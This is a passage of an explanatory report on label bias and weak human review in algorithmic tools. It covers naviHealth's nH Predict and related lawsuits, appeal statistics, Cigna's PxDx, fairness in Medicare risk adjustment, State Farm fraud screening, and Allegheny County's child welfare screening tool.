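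The Senate staff describe a naviHealth printout for a patient who entered a facility on 3 June 2019. It projected 16.6 days of care, based on "similar patients". The patient's lawyer said that naviHealth denied further cover on day 17. This case shows how an estimated average can end up being used as a limit, but a single case that a lawyer brought to Congress cannot show how often this happens.

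A former naviHealth case manager told the health news outlet STAT that the tool ignored many things that affect recovery, including a patient's other illnesses and complications such as pneumonia. A reviewer could easily find these in the patient's chart.

### Why a past stay is a proxy for need

The target is the number of days a patient needs a skilled nursing facility. Medicare's test is whether the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can, in practice, get it only in such a facility. Nobody records the date a patient stops meeting this test. The records contain the date the patient left, and patients leave for many reasons.

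The length of a patient's stay depends partly on money. Medicare patients start to owe a daily copayment after 20 days, and cover normally runs out at 100 days. An earlier insurer may have stopped paying, in which case the length of the stay reflects that insurer's decision. A patient with a healthy spouse can go home sooner than a patient who lives alone, even if both have recovered equally well. Discharge practices also differ between facilities, and some areas have more home nursing than others.

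Some of these influences lengthen stays. A patient who lives alone may remain in a facility after their therapy has stopped helping, so the record can overstate the need for skilled care. UnitedHealth could fairly argue that some past stays were too long. The Senate staff cite research showing that Medicare Advantage members use less post-acute care than people in traditional Medicare. They also cite some studies in which Medicare Advantage members did as well or better, for example by returning to hospital less often.

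A small invented example shows how the label can understate one group's need. Groups A and B each have four patients, who need 10, 20, 30 and 40 days. Group A patients can afford the copayment and stay as long as they need to, for an average of 25 days. Group B patients leave when the copayment begins, so their recorded stays are 10, 20, 20 and 20 days, for an average of 17.5. A model that can distinguish the groups, perhaps through living situation, will forecast 25 days for the next patient from A and 17.5 for an equally ill patient from B. A model that cannot distinguish them will forecast 21.25 days for both, which is less than the 25 days that patients in each group need on average.

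Forecasts could also fall over time if they shorten the stays on which later forecasts are based. Suppose an insurer starts with accurate records for group A and ends everyone's cover at the forecast of 25 days. The stays become 10, 20, 25 and 25 days. If those stays enter the database, the next forecast is 20 days and the one after is 17.5, although nobody's needs have changed. There is no public evidence on whether naviHealth's database has this problem.

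Given how the label is made, we expect nH Predict to understate need most for patients who resemble earlier patients who ran out of money or cover, or who went home to unpaid care from relatives, and for patients with complications that the tool does not count. Low income does not always lead to a short stay, because Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, can pay the copayment for the poorest patients. People slightly better off may have more trouble paying it.

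No public study appears to have measured nH Predict's errors by race or income. Nobody outside UnitedHealth has published the tool's forecasts alongside medical records, the kind of data that exposed the bias in Impact Pro. Label bias is therefore a reasonable but unconfirmed suspicion. *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (Raza, Gerke and Silcox, 2026) calls for more transparency about how such tools approve or deny claims, and the missing error rates are one example of why it is needed.

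### From the forecast to a denial

UnitedHealth's court filing describes the following process for patients already in a facility.

1. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, follows the patient's progress. The coordinator uses nH Predict to help choose the date of the next review. About 1,500 coordinators do this work.
2. On that date the coordinator collects records from the facility and either approves more days or refers the case to a doctor. Coordinators can approve care but cannot deny it.
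3. A medical director, who is a licensed physician, reviews the patient's clinical information and decides. naviHealth has about 122 medical directors, each of whom gets eight to twelve weeks of training.
4. If the medical director ends cover, the patient receives a notice and can appeal.

UnitedHealth Group maintains that only medical directors deny care, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. On this account, the forecast affects planning and the timing of reviews but not the doctor's decision.

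Timing alone can matter, though. A patient with a short forecast may face a review earlier, and several more if they recover slowly. Suppose each review has a 10% chance of wrongly ending a patient's cover. The chance of wrongly losing cover is then 10% with one review and 27% with three (1 − 0.9³). A forecast that was too short for one group would therefore lead to more wrongful denials in that group, even if no medical director ever saw the forecast. UnitedHealth points out that coordinators make the final decision on the schedule, so they could prevent this by setting later dates for patients who are obviously far from ready.

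Former employees, however, told Casey Ross and Bob Herman, the STAT reporters who investigated naviHealth in 2023, that the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that a patient needed more time. The Association of Health Care Journalists summarises the investigation in *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024).

Both accounts could be partly true. The Senate staff note that the criteria for many post-acute stays are so flexible that only close inspection would reveal a wrongful denial. A doctor who believes that similar patients usually leave by day 17 may read an ambiguous chart as showing that the patient is ready to leave, and may sincerely think they applied Medicare's criteria. To test this, researchers would have to give doctors the same charts with different forecasts or no forecast. No such test of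 naviHealth's medical directors seems to be public.

### The 1% target

STAT obtained internal documents showing that naviHealth first aimed to keep patients' stays within 3% of the projected days, then narrowed the margin to 1% for 2023. The reporters' Online Journalism Awards entry, *Denied by AI*, adds that staff were under pressure to follow the forecasts almost exactly or risk being fired. UnitedHealth and naviHealth had repeatedly told the reporters that the algorithm was only a guide.

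One percent of a 16.6-day forecast is about four hours. However, STAT describes an overall target, so a short stay could presumably offset a long one. Suppose a coordinator has 20 patients with forecasts of 17 days each, or 340 days in total. The margin for the whole caseload is 3.4 days. If one patient needs an extra week, that is about twice the margin, and the coordinator can meet the target only if other patients leave early.

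No rule stops the coordinator from approving the extra week, but they can lose their job for doing so and risk nothing by following the forecast. Sterz and colleagues' warning about staff with conflicting duties applies here, because the person who should notice that the forecast is wrong is also judged on matching it.

The target leaves coordinators some room to correct random errors in the forecasts but almost none to correct label bias. If forecasts are right on average and wrong only at random, a good coordinator will extend some stays and shorten others, and the total will come out near the forecast. A coordinator could use a lot of judgement and still meet the target. If label bias makes the forecasts systematically too short, a good coordinator will extend many stays and shorten few. Suppose the 20 patients really need 374 days in total, 10% more than forecast. A coordinator who gets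 every case right will then deviate from the forecast by ten times as much as the target allows.

This reasoning depends on how naviHealth applied the target, which litigation may establish. The public evidence is internal documents that STAT obtained and statements by former employees. No court has yet ruled on either.

### What the Senate investigation found

The Senate staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. They focused on prior authorization, in which an insurer decides whether to cover care before the patient receives it. UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of requests for post-acute care in 2019, 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities, its denial rate rose from 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth handled those requests. Over the same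 period, its denial rate for all types of care barely changed, from 7.3% to 7.6%.

A change in admission rules does not seem to explain the increase. Medicare relaxed some requirements for these facilities from March 2020 until May 2023, which should have made denials less common.

But the figures do not show that nH Predict caused the increase either. They concern admission to a facility, whereas the dispute over nH Predict is mainly about how long patients may stay. A naviHealth presentation from January 2022 described a coordinator using the tool "to determine optimal" placement after hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the Senate staff that the document was wrong if it meant that the tool decided admissions. The company wrote in its 2026 court filing that medical directors had never relied on nH Predict to deny prior authorization, and that coordinators had not used it for any part of prior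 authorization reviews since May 2023. The second statement suggests that coordinators did use it in some way before then.

In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare also tested a model that approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to staff. According to the minutes of a company committee, staff worked faster and denied more requests, and the extra denials were due to evidence against approval that the first review had missed. The software may have helped clinicians find real problems. But if it drew their attention only to reasons for denial, they would still miss evidence in the patient's favour, and denials would rise even if every reason were accurate.

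The staff found that reviewers can become stricter without any prediction. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals, which treat the most seriously ill patients after a hospital stay, rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022. In late 2021 the company had held training sessions that stressed the cost of these hospitals and taught reviewers how to explain denials. The staff had no evidence of how far Humana used predictive technology to deny care. They called the insurers' figures troubling whether the denials came from technology or human judgement, which is fair because the data cannot separate the two.

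### The lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Humana

The families of two deceased UnitedHealthcare members sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023 (Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group). They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to end cover, knowing the tool was often wrong, and they want to represent other members in the same position. A company spokesperson told the trade publication Healthcare Dive that decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan, and that the lawsuit "has no merit".

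In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. These claims depend on whether UnitedHealthcare kept a promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions.

Whether physicians made the denials is a much narrower question than whether their review was any good. UnitedHealth might win by proving that a physician made every denial, even if the physicians nearly always agreed with the forecast. The plaintiffs would have to persuade the court that a physician who merely endorses a forecast has not made a decision.

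UnitedHealth asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether it had used nH Predict in place of medical directors. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in September 2025, and on 9 March 2026 she ordered the company to hand over much more. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), UnitedHealth must produce:

- its policies and training materials for claims involving skilled nursing facilities, from January 2017 onwards;
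- documents analysing nH Predict, and documents about its development and purpose, including whether the company designed it to supplant doctors' decisions;
- performance, pay and disciplinary documents for care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about post-acute care;
- documents from the internal board that reviewed the company's use of AI;
- the names and contact details of the staff involved in ending cover for 300 members of the proposed class.

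The performance documents should show how the 1% target worked. But Elkins did not require UnitedHealth to produce the tool's data, rules, source code or underlying medical guidelines, because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to a contract claim. The case may therefore reveal much about how staff used the forecasts, but not whether the forecasts were worse for some groups than for others.

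Elkins put off the central factual dispute, which is whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over UnitedHealth's request to add a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that would in effect change prices filed with a regulator. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the families objected that the deadline for such a request had passed more than a year earlier. The court had not yet decided whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts.

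Humana members brought a similar proposed class action, Barrows v. Humana, in federal court in Kentucky in December 2023. They also allege that the insurer used nH Predict to override doctors' judgement. Humana told the Senate subcommittee, as UnitedHealthcare and CVS did, that only a physician can issue a final denial on medical grounds. Its internal policy uses the term "augmented intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" to emphasise that people stay involved in decisions. The Senate staff noted that the policy used "artificial intelligence" in its section on outside contractors, and suggested that naviHealth may have had more freedom to leave people out of decisions, though the wording alone is weak evidence for this.

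### Appeals as a second human review

The Lokken complaint alleges that more than 90% of nH Predict denials are reversed when patients appeal, and many reports have treated this as the tool's error rate. The complaint also alleges that about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean about 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and the other 9,980 denials would never be reviewed again.

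Suppose that appeals always reach the right answer. If a is the share of denials that people appeal and r is the share of appeals that succeed, the true error rate lies somewhere between

a × r and 1 − a × (1 − r)

Based on the complaint's numbers, the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if every unchallenged denial was correct, to 99.98%, if every one was wrong.

Official figures for Medicare Advantage show much higher appeal rates than 0.2%. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers denied 7.7% of requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. The inspector general of the US health department examined 19 insurers' decisions from June 2024 on admission to skilled nursing facilities.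 *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026), from PALTmed, a society for doctors who work in such facilities, reports that the insurers denied 12% of admission requests. People appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed.

| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
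|---|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as the Lokken complaint alleges | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% | 99.98% |
| All Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Admission to skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |

The last two rows do not cover decisions to end a stay, which is where nH Predict matters most.

A random sample of denials gives a much better estimate of how often denials are wrong than appeals do. The inspector general's office examined such a sample from 2019, and the Senate staff report that 13% of the denied requests for prior authorization should have been approved. KFF found that more than 80% of appeals succeeded that year. Most of this difference probably arises because patients and doctors are more likely to challenge a denial when they have a strong case. Some denials are also reversed because the appeal included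 a document that was missing from the original request, so the first reviewer may have made a reasonable decision on an incomplete file. The 13% covers all kinds of care, and the rate for post-acute care could well be higher, since the inspector general identified it as especially prone to wrongful denials.

Success rates also depend on how the appeals system works. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that, for decisions from 2025, 67% of appeals succeeded in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans run by private insurers, and 43% in plans bought through the federal insurance marketplace. (The 67% is an enrolment-weighted average of the largest insurers, so it does not necessarily mean the rate has fallen since 2024.) If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent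 reviewer, a step the other two systems lack. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers take appeals more seriously.

According to the American Hospital Association's account of the inspector general's report, naviHealth processed half of all requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities and denied 14% of those it processed. Insurers that handled requests themselves denied 11%, and other contractors denied 9%. After appeals, insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials. naviHealth may have received weaker requests. But if most of its extra denials had been justified, we might expect its denials to be upheld on appeal more often than average, and they were not.

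Appeals are a second human review, and they work very well for the people who use them, but a denial stands unless somebody appeals. A patient recovering from a stroke may be unable to write an appeal and may have no relative to do it for them. Meanwhile, the patient must leave or pay, and an average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost about $14,650 in 2022. If people with less money or help appeal less often, the appeals process will correct more errors for those who are better off, which could widen the gap between groups even as decisions become more accurate overall. None of these figures breaks appeals down by race or income.

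Medicare Advantage insurers reverse a much larger share of payment denials issued after treatment than of prior authorization denials. *Variation in medical claim denials*, an analysis of a large set of insurance claims, found that they eventually reversed 60.8% of their initial payment denials for professional services, such as doctors' visits. For prior authorization in 2024, the figure is about 9% (11.5% × 80.7%). Some of the reversed payment denials were probably simple billing mistakes. But a medical practice that has already treated the patient loses money if the denial stands, and it usually employs people to dispute denials.

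In December 2022 and January 2023, UnitedHealthcare employees discussed whether machine learning could identify post-acute cases likely to lead to an appeal, so that staff could act on them earlier. One manager described the goal as making the correct decision early enough to avoid an appeal. This could help patients, but appeals are themselves a proxy label for wrongful denials. If the insurer took extra care only with people who seemed likely to appeal, those who rarely appeal would keep getting worse decisions. The Senate staff do not report that the company ever built such a model.

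### Cigna's PxDx: sign-off without a prediction

In the naviHealth case, it is hard to tell how much harm comes from a bad label and how much from weak review. Weak review is easier to see in PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system at the insurer Cigna, because PxDx does not predict anything. It checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is on Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses for that treatment. If it is not, the system marks the claim for denial and sends the denial to a doctor for approval.

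In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described approving denials in batches of 50 without opening the patients' files.

No reviewer can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so these doctors could not have corrected any mistakes the system made. They had medical training, formal authority and access to the records, but no one expected them to read them. A better label would not have helped, because PxDx had no label to improve. Training the doctors to be more sceptical of algorithms would not have helped either, unless Cigna had also given them time to check the files.

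The report did not establish how many of the denials were wrong. If Cigna's list is accurate, many of the claims may have deserved denial, and a careful doctor would have denied them too, only more slowly. A fixed list can still affect groups differently, for example if doctors in busy clinics enter vaguer diagnoses, but nobody seems to have measured this for PxDx.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that does not use AI, that it speeds up payment for common and relatively cheap tests, and that it denies nobody care because the review happens after treatment. A denial at that stage does not prevent the treatment, but it may leave the patient with the bill. Cigna customers sued in federal court in California in July 2023 (Kisting-Leung v. Cigna), arguing that the company had promised them a medical director's judgement but used an algorithm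 instead. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to go ahead.

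## Insurance payments and fraud flags built on past claims

An insurer has to predict what its customers will cost, or it may charge too little and run out of money. Cost is the target for that purpose. If patients cost $2,000 per condition in group A and $1,500 in group B, an insurer that budgets with those figures has made no mistake. The same forecast becomes a proxy when someone uses it to decide who gets extra care, as with Impact Pro, or how much money should go to a group's care.

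Insurers also screen claims for fraud, where the aim is to identify dishonest claims rather than predict cost. In a dispute between insurers and the U.S. Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), Judge Pallmeyer (2024) observed that premiums have to reflect expected cost but that claims processing involves no actuarial decisions. Past claims records may be a poor guide to which claims are dishonest.

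### How Medicare sets payments to private plans

Medicare pays Medicare Advantage plans more for members it expects to cost more, a practice called risk adjustment. If it paid the same amount for every member, plans would profit by attracting healthy people and avoiding sick ones.

Medicare estimates its formula from people in traditional Medicare, where the government pays for each service directly. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, built a close copy using records for 4.4 million people aged 65 or over. It works like this:

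1. Doctors and hospitals record diagnoses during the year. Software sorts 9,474 diagnosis codes into 86 categories of illness.
2. A linear regression estimates how many dollars each category adds to a person's spending in the following year. It does the same for age, sex and whether the person first joined Medicare because of a disability.
3. For each member, Medicare adds up the dollar amounts that apply.

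Past spending therefore sets the price of each condition, and diagnoses determine which prices apply to a member. The formula does not include race.

The predictions are very rough for individuals. The copy explained 12.7% of the variation in spending, and its average error of $8,359 was about as large as average spending. A plan with many members can tolerate these errors, because random errors mostly cancel out across members.

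### Payments above spending but below need

Suppose that 80% of the people with a condition belong to group A and 20% to group B. A formula that ignores group will set the price at

0.8 × $2,000 + 0.2 × $1,500 = $1,900

The plan receives $9,500 for a member of B with five conditions. This is too high as a forecast of spending, since traditional Medicare spends $7,500 on such a person, but too low as a measure of need, since it spends $10,000 on an equally ill person from A. If doctors have diagnosed only four of the five conditions, the payment drops to $7,600.

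Reitsma and colleagues found this pattern in the real data. To estimate what fair payments might be, they worked out how much White patients cost given their age, sex, county, disability history and number of diagnosed conditions, then applied those amounts to everyone else. The figures below are annual averages per person, calculated from their results.

| Group | Actual spending | Payment under the formula | Payment at the fair target |
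|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $7,734 | $8,425 | $8,943 |
| Hispanic | $6,550 | $7,638 | $8,151 |
| Asian or Other Pacific Islander | $5,868 | $7,381 | $7,985 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | $9,043 | $8,595 | $8,895 |
| White | $8,557 | $8,428 | no target set |

The formula already pays $691 more than actual spending for Black patients, which closes a little over half of the gap between spending and the target. Reaching the target would take another $518. For American Indian and Alaska Native patients, both the formula's payment and the target are lower than actual spending.

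*Risk Adjustment And Promoting Health Equity In Population-Based Payment* (2023) suggests that Black and Hispanic patients need more care than White patients, despite lower spending. It found that the formula overpredicts spending for Black and Hispanic patients by $376 to $1,264 a year, although their health and ability to function are worse than those of White patients after risk adjustment. *Disparities in Health Care Spending and Utilization Among Black and White Medicaid Enrollees*, which covered nearly two million people in 2016, found that Black enrollees received less of the recommended care for acute and chronic conditions and made many more emergency visits, but had higher rates of preventive screening. The differences remained among patients of the same doctors.

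The size of the shortfall is much less certain than its direction. Reitsma and colleagues warn that their targets are probably too low because the targets rely on diagnoses, which miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor. They also left out people who have both Medicare and Medicaid, who tend to be the poorest.

But the targets could also be too high, because they are based on the number of conditions a patient has, regardless of which ones. At the hospital in Obermeyer's study, differences in specific illnesses seemed to explain about a third of the spending gap between equally ill Black and White patients. The Medicare formula underpays for White patients by only $129 on average, so paying for Black patients' particular illnesses at the rates for White patients might add much less than $518. Reitsma and colleagues present the targets as a way to test their methods and say that real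 ones would need wide consultation.

### Changing the formula

Nobody reviews each of these payments, and doing so would not help much. An auditor who confirmed that every diagnosis on file was genuine would approve the payment. The error is in how much the formula pays for a condition, so Medicare can correct it only by changing the formula.

Adding race as a predictor would make matters worse. In the example above, it would cut the payment per condition for patients from B to $1,500 from $1,900. Adding measures of poverty could have the same effect if poor people get less care, which is why *Risk Adjustment And Promoting Health Equity In Population-Based Payment* calls social risk factors potentially "counterproductive" as predictors. Tradeoffs' *How a Medicare Payment Fix Could Worsen Disparities* describes a similar problem with a proposal to make payments harder for plans to manipulate.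 Researchers who tested it found that Medicare spent $574 less on Black patients and $1,462 less on Hispanic patients than on White patients, so the new payments might entrench those gaps.

Reitsma and colleagues tested two ways to raise payments deliberately. In the simpler one, postprocessing, Medicare runs the usual formula and then adds a fixed sum for each member of an underserved group, such as $518 for each Black member. To keep total spending the same, it subtracts about $68 for each White member.

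The alternative is constrained regression, which finds the condition prices that best fit past spending among those that give each underserved group its target payment on average and leave total spending unchanged. This raises the prices of conditions that are especially common in those groups and lowers others. Half of the price changes were between a $68 cut and a $30 increase. A higher price for a condition raises the payment for everyone who has it, whatever their race, and more of the money goes to poorer counties.

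Both methods reached the targets with almost no loss of accuracy. The share of variation explained fell by less than 0.1 percentage points, and the average error rose by at most $21. Constrained regression seems the better choice because it also helps people outside the named groups and does not make anyone's payment depend directly on race.

Neither method ensures that the money reaches patients. *Fair regression for health care spending* notes that insurers lose money on groups whose costs a formula underpredicts, and cites evidence that they adjust their drug coverage and services in response. Overpayment encourages insurers to attract members from these groups, but a plan could enrol more Black members and keep the extra $518 as profit. Reitsma and colleagues say Medicare would need a separate system to make plans spend the money on reducing disparities.

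Medicare used neither method when the study appeared in August 2025. The Netherlands has used constrained regression to set fair payments for people with several chronic illnesses. Massachusetts has used social factors to inform its Medicaid payments since October 2016, according to *Paying for Medical and Social Complexity in Massachusetts Medicaid*, which argues that payments should reflect the cost of meeting people's needs rather than mirror "historical, possibly inequitable, spending". Social factors raise payments where disadvantage leads to more spending and lower them where it leads to less, so whether they help depends on the data. Massachusetts researchers therefore checked a newer primary care formula, which pays slightly more for minority populations, according to *Supporting Primary Care for Medically and Socially Complex Patients in Medicaid Managed Care*.

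### Huskey v. State Farm

In March 2022 a storm tore the roof covering off four attached townhouses in Evanston, Illinois. Riian Wynn, who is Black, and a White neighbour both had policies with State Farm, the largest home insurer in the United States, and they filed claims on the same day. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023), Wynn's claim took about three months longer to settle, required more documents and inspections, and led to a less generous payment. Wynn had to deal with State Farm employees at least 50 times.

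Wynn joined a lawsuit that Jacqueline Huskey, another Black homeowner, filed in federal court in December 2022. They allege that since at least 2018 State Farm has used algorithms to predict fraud and to separate simple claims, which it pays almost immediately, from "high touch" claims, which get extra scrutiny. They say this subjects Black homeowners to more scrutiny than White homeowners. They are suing under the Fair Housing Act for disparate impact, which covers policies that harm one group more than another even if nobody intended it.

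Their main evidence is a 2021 survey by the polling company YouGov of 648 White and 151 Black State Farm policyholders in six Midwestern states.

| Experience with a claim | White | Black | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Farm paid within a month | 39% | 30% | under 5% |
| State Farm asked for additional materials | 46% | 64% | under 1% |
| Three or more interactions with staff | 49% | 58% | under 10% |

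The gap in paperwork is the most convincing. Even allowing for the small number of Black respondents, it is probably between 9 and 27 percentage points. But the survey shows only that Black and White policyholders reported different experiences. It did not record whether an algorithm had flagged their claims, and the gap could partly reflect differences in the damage, the size of the claims or local repair costs.

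State Farm made some of these points in its *Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Amended Complaint* (2023). It called the survey's cut-offs arbitrary, said there was no sign that the survey controlled for anything except race, and objected that the plaintiffs had not identified any particular algorithm. In the *Joint Initial Status Report* (2023), it also said that it had not screened either woman's claim for fraud. If so, a fraud score could not have caused their delays, though another sorting tool or the staff might have.

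### Why fraud records would make a biased label

A fraud score is meant to predict whether a claim is dishonest, but an insurer rarely knows this unless someone has investigated the claim. The complaint quotes the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group: "You can't find fraud in a claim you don't investigate."

An invented example shows how much the label matters. Groups A and B each submit 10,000 claims, and 2% of each group's claims are fraudulent. Investigators open a random 10% of A's claims and a random 20% of B's, and they catch every fraud in the claims they open.

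| What the model learns to predict | Rate in group A | Rate in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud (the target) | 2% | 2% |
| An investigator opened the claim | 10% | 20% |
| An investigator found fraud, counting unopened claims as honest | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| An investigator found fraud, counting only opened claims | 2% | 2% |

A model trained on either of the middle two labels will learn that claims from B are twice as suspicious as claims from A. If its scores then lead investigators to open twice as many claims from B, next year's records will seem to confirm the pattern. The last label avoids this problem only because the investigators chose claims at random. If they open only the most suspicious claims from A but mildly odd ones from B, a larger share of the opened claims from A will be fraudulent, and the model will be biased against A.

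### When the review is the harm

A careful reviewer can prevent the refusal of a wrongly flagged claim, but the review takes time and effort from the claimant, whose roof may still be leaking. Huskey alleges that water damaged the kitchen and two bathrooms while State Farm was handling the claim.

In the example, investigators open the claims of 980 honest people from A and 1,960 from B. Even if they correctly pay every claim in the end, twice as many honest people in B as in A have had to wait and produce documents. An audit that compared only final approvals would find no disparity. Requiring a second person to examine every flagged claim could widen the gap by delaying the same people again.

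Some claimants may also give up, as the complaint suggests. If an insurer records abandoned claims as suspicious, claimants who quit because the process wore them down will make their group look more fraudulent in the next round of data.

Review could reduce the burden if a claims handler checked the file and withdrew weak flags before contacting the claimant. The handler would need reliable evidence that the claimant was honest and permission to let a flagged claim through quickly. The complaint alleges that State Farm's staff instead treat flagged claimants with more suspicion and less courtesy, but it contains no data on this.

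### What the court has decided and what remains unknown

In September 2023, Judge Virginia Kendall of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois dismissed two of the plaintiffs' three claims and let the third go ahead. She wrote in her *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023) that the plaintiffs needed only a "plausible—rather than airtight" disparity at this stage. The ruling did not find that State Farm had discriminated or that a biased algorithm existed.

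The case has moved slowly since. In a February 2024 order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, Magistrate Judge Sunil Harjani noted that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether any such tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". He limited the first stage of evidence-gathering to tools that sort suspicious or complex claims from simple ones, and left statistical data on claims for the second. In January 2025 another magistrate judge granted State Farm's request for a protective order and mostly refused the plaintiffs' request for more documents, according to the court's *Notification of Docket Entry* (2025). The two sides were still gathering evidence in February 2026, and the court had not decided whether the plaintiffs could represent other Black policyholders.

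The law may also change. In January 2026 HUD proposed to withdraw its disparate-impact regulations. Lehman (2026), in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, explains that courts would then have to decide for themselves when such claims are valid. Withdrawal would not necessarily end the case, because the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015.

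It is therefore unknown whether State Farm's screening has label bias. The company has not published what its tools predict, what records they were trained on, how often they flag Black and White customers, or how often staff withdraw a flag. According to the complaint, State Farm could easily test for a disparity by comparing results across neighbourhoods or by inferring customers' race. That would show whether the tools flag Black customers more often. To learn whether the extra flags are mistaken, State Farm would also have to investigate a random sample of claims from both groups.

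## Child welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania

Staff in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, decide which families reported for suspected child neglect to investigate. The county gives each of these families a score and, unlike State Farm, has let outside researchers see both the scores and the staff's decisions.

Human review has a better chance of correcting the score here than in the health care and insurance cases. Staff consider these reports whatever the score, so they can refer a family for investigation when its score is too low, as well as spare one whose score is too high. The score comes from county records, while the staff also know what the caller said. Mistakes in both directions are harmful, because an investigation can protect a child, but it can also be traumatic and is the first step towards placing a child in foster care.

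### How the screening tool works

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report alleging abuse as the law defines it. Staff can choose whether to investigate the others, which mostly allege neglect and make up about 85% of reports. About half of these reports involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of the county's residents are Black, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026).

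The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, describe how staff used the first version:

1. A screener took the call, looked up the family's records, assessed the danger to the children and recommended whether to investigate.
2. The screener then ran the tool, which drew on county records about the people named in the report, including earlier reports, criminal history, and use of public benefits and mental health services. Race was not an input.
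3. One model predicted re-referral, meaning that somebody would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. A second model predicted removal, meaning that the child would enter foster care within two years if it did.
4. The tool turned each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest score that any child in the report received from either model.
5. A supervisor read the report and the score and made the final decision.

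If any child's removal score was 18 or more, investigation was the default, and a supervisor who overrode it had to document why. About 29% of children had scores this high in the tool's first two years. Supervisors declined to investigate 21% of them.

The county stopped predicting re-referral in 2018, so newer versions of its tool predict only removal from the home. It also added a default of not opening investigations for some older children with low scores, which staff can override without a supervisor's approval.

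### Why removal is a biased label

The tool is meant to estimate whether a child is in danger of abuse or neglect. Much maltreatment goes unnoticed, so the tool instead predicts events in the county's records. But the county helps produce those events. As one screener told Cheng and colleagues, "we're the only ones that can remove the children." A child enters foster care after an investigator visits, the agency asks for a removal and a court agrees.

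The removal model was trained on families the county had investigated, which avoids treating uninvestigated families as safe. Its scores would still reflect any tendency to remove some children more readily than others. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research from Michigan, which found that calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about White children with the same potential for future maltreatment. If the same were true in Allegheny County, then for every 40 White children removed, the county would remove 62 Black children from an equal number of calls with the same potential for maltreatment (40 × 1.55). A model trained on those removals would give the Black children higher risk scores.

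Screeners had other objections to the labels. Some said that foster care often follows a conflict between a teenager and a parent rather than abuse, and that many children in real danger never enter it. Some also objected to re-referral, because people sometimes use the hotline against each other. The researchers watched a screener handle a report about a divorced couple who had reported each other three times, and no investigator had ever confirmed an allegation.

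Some of the racial difference in scores probably reflects a difference in danger rather than the label, but nobody knows how much. Rittenhouse and colleagues point to evidence that poverty causes maltreatment, and that national differences in confirmed abuse between Black and White children resemble those in infant mortality and premature birth.

### The gap with and without the workers

Cheng and colleagues compared the staff's decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more and no others. Under that policy, the county would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of White children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The staff, using the score, investigated 61.8% and 52.8%, a gap of 9 points. Several studies of judges who use risk scores have instead found that overrides widened the racial gap.

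In April 2022 the county sent the researchers a new dataset that identified individual children and open cases more reliably. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations with this dataset in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The number of records fell from 51,750 to 35,697, and every figure changed.

| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (points) |
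|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone, original data | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20 |
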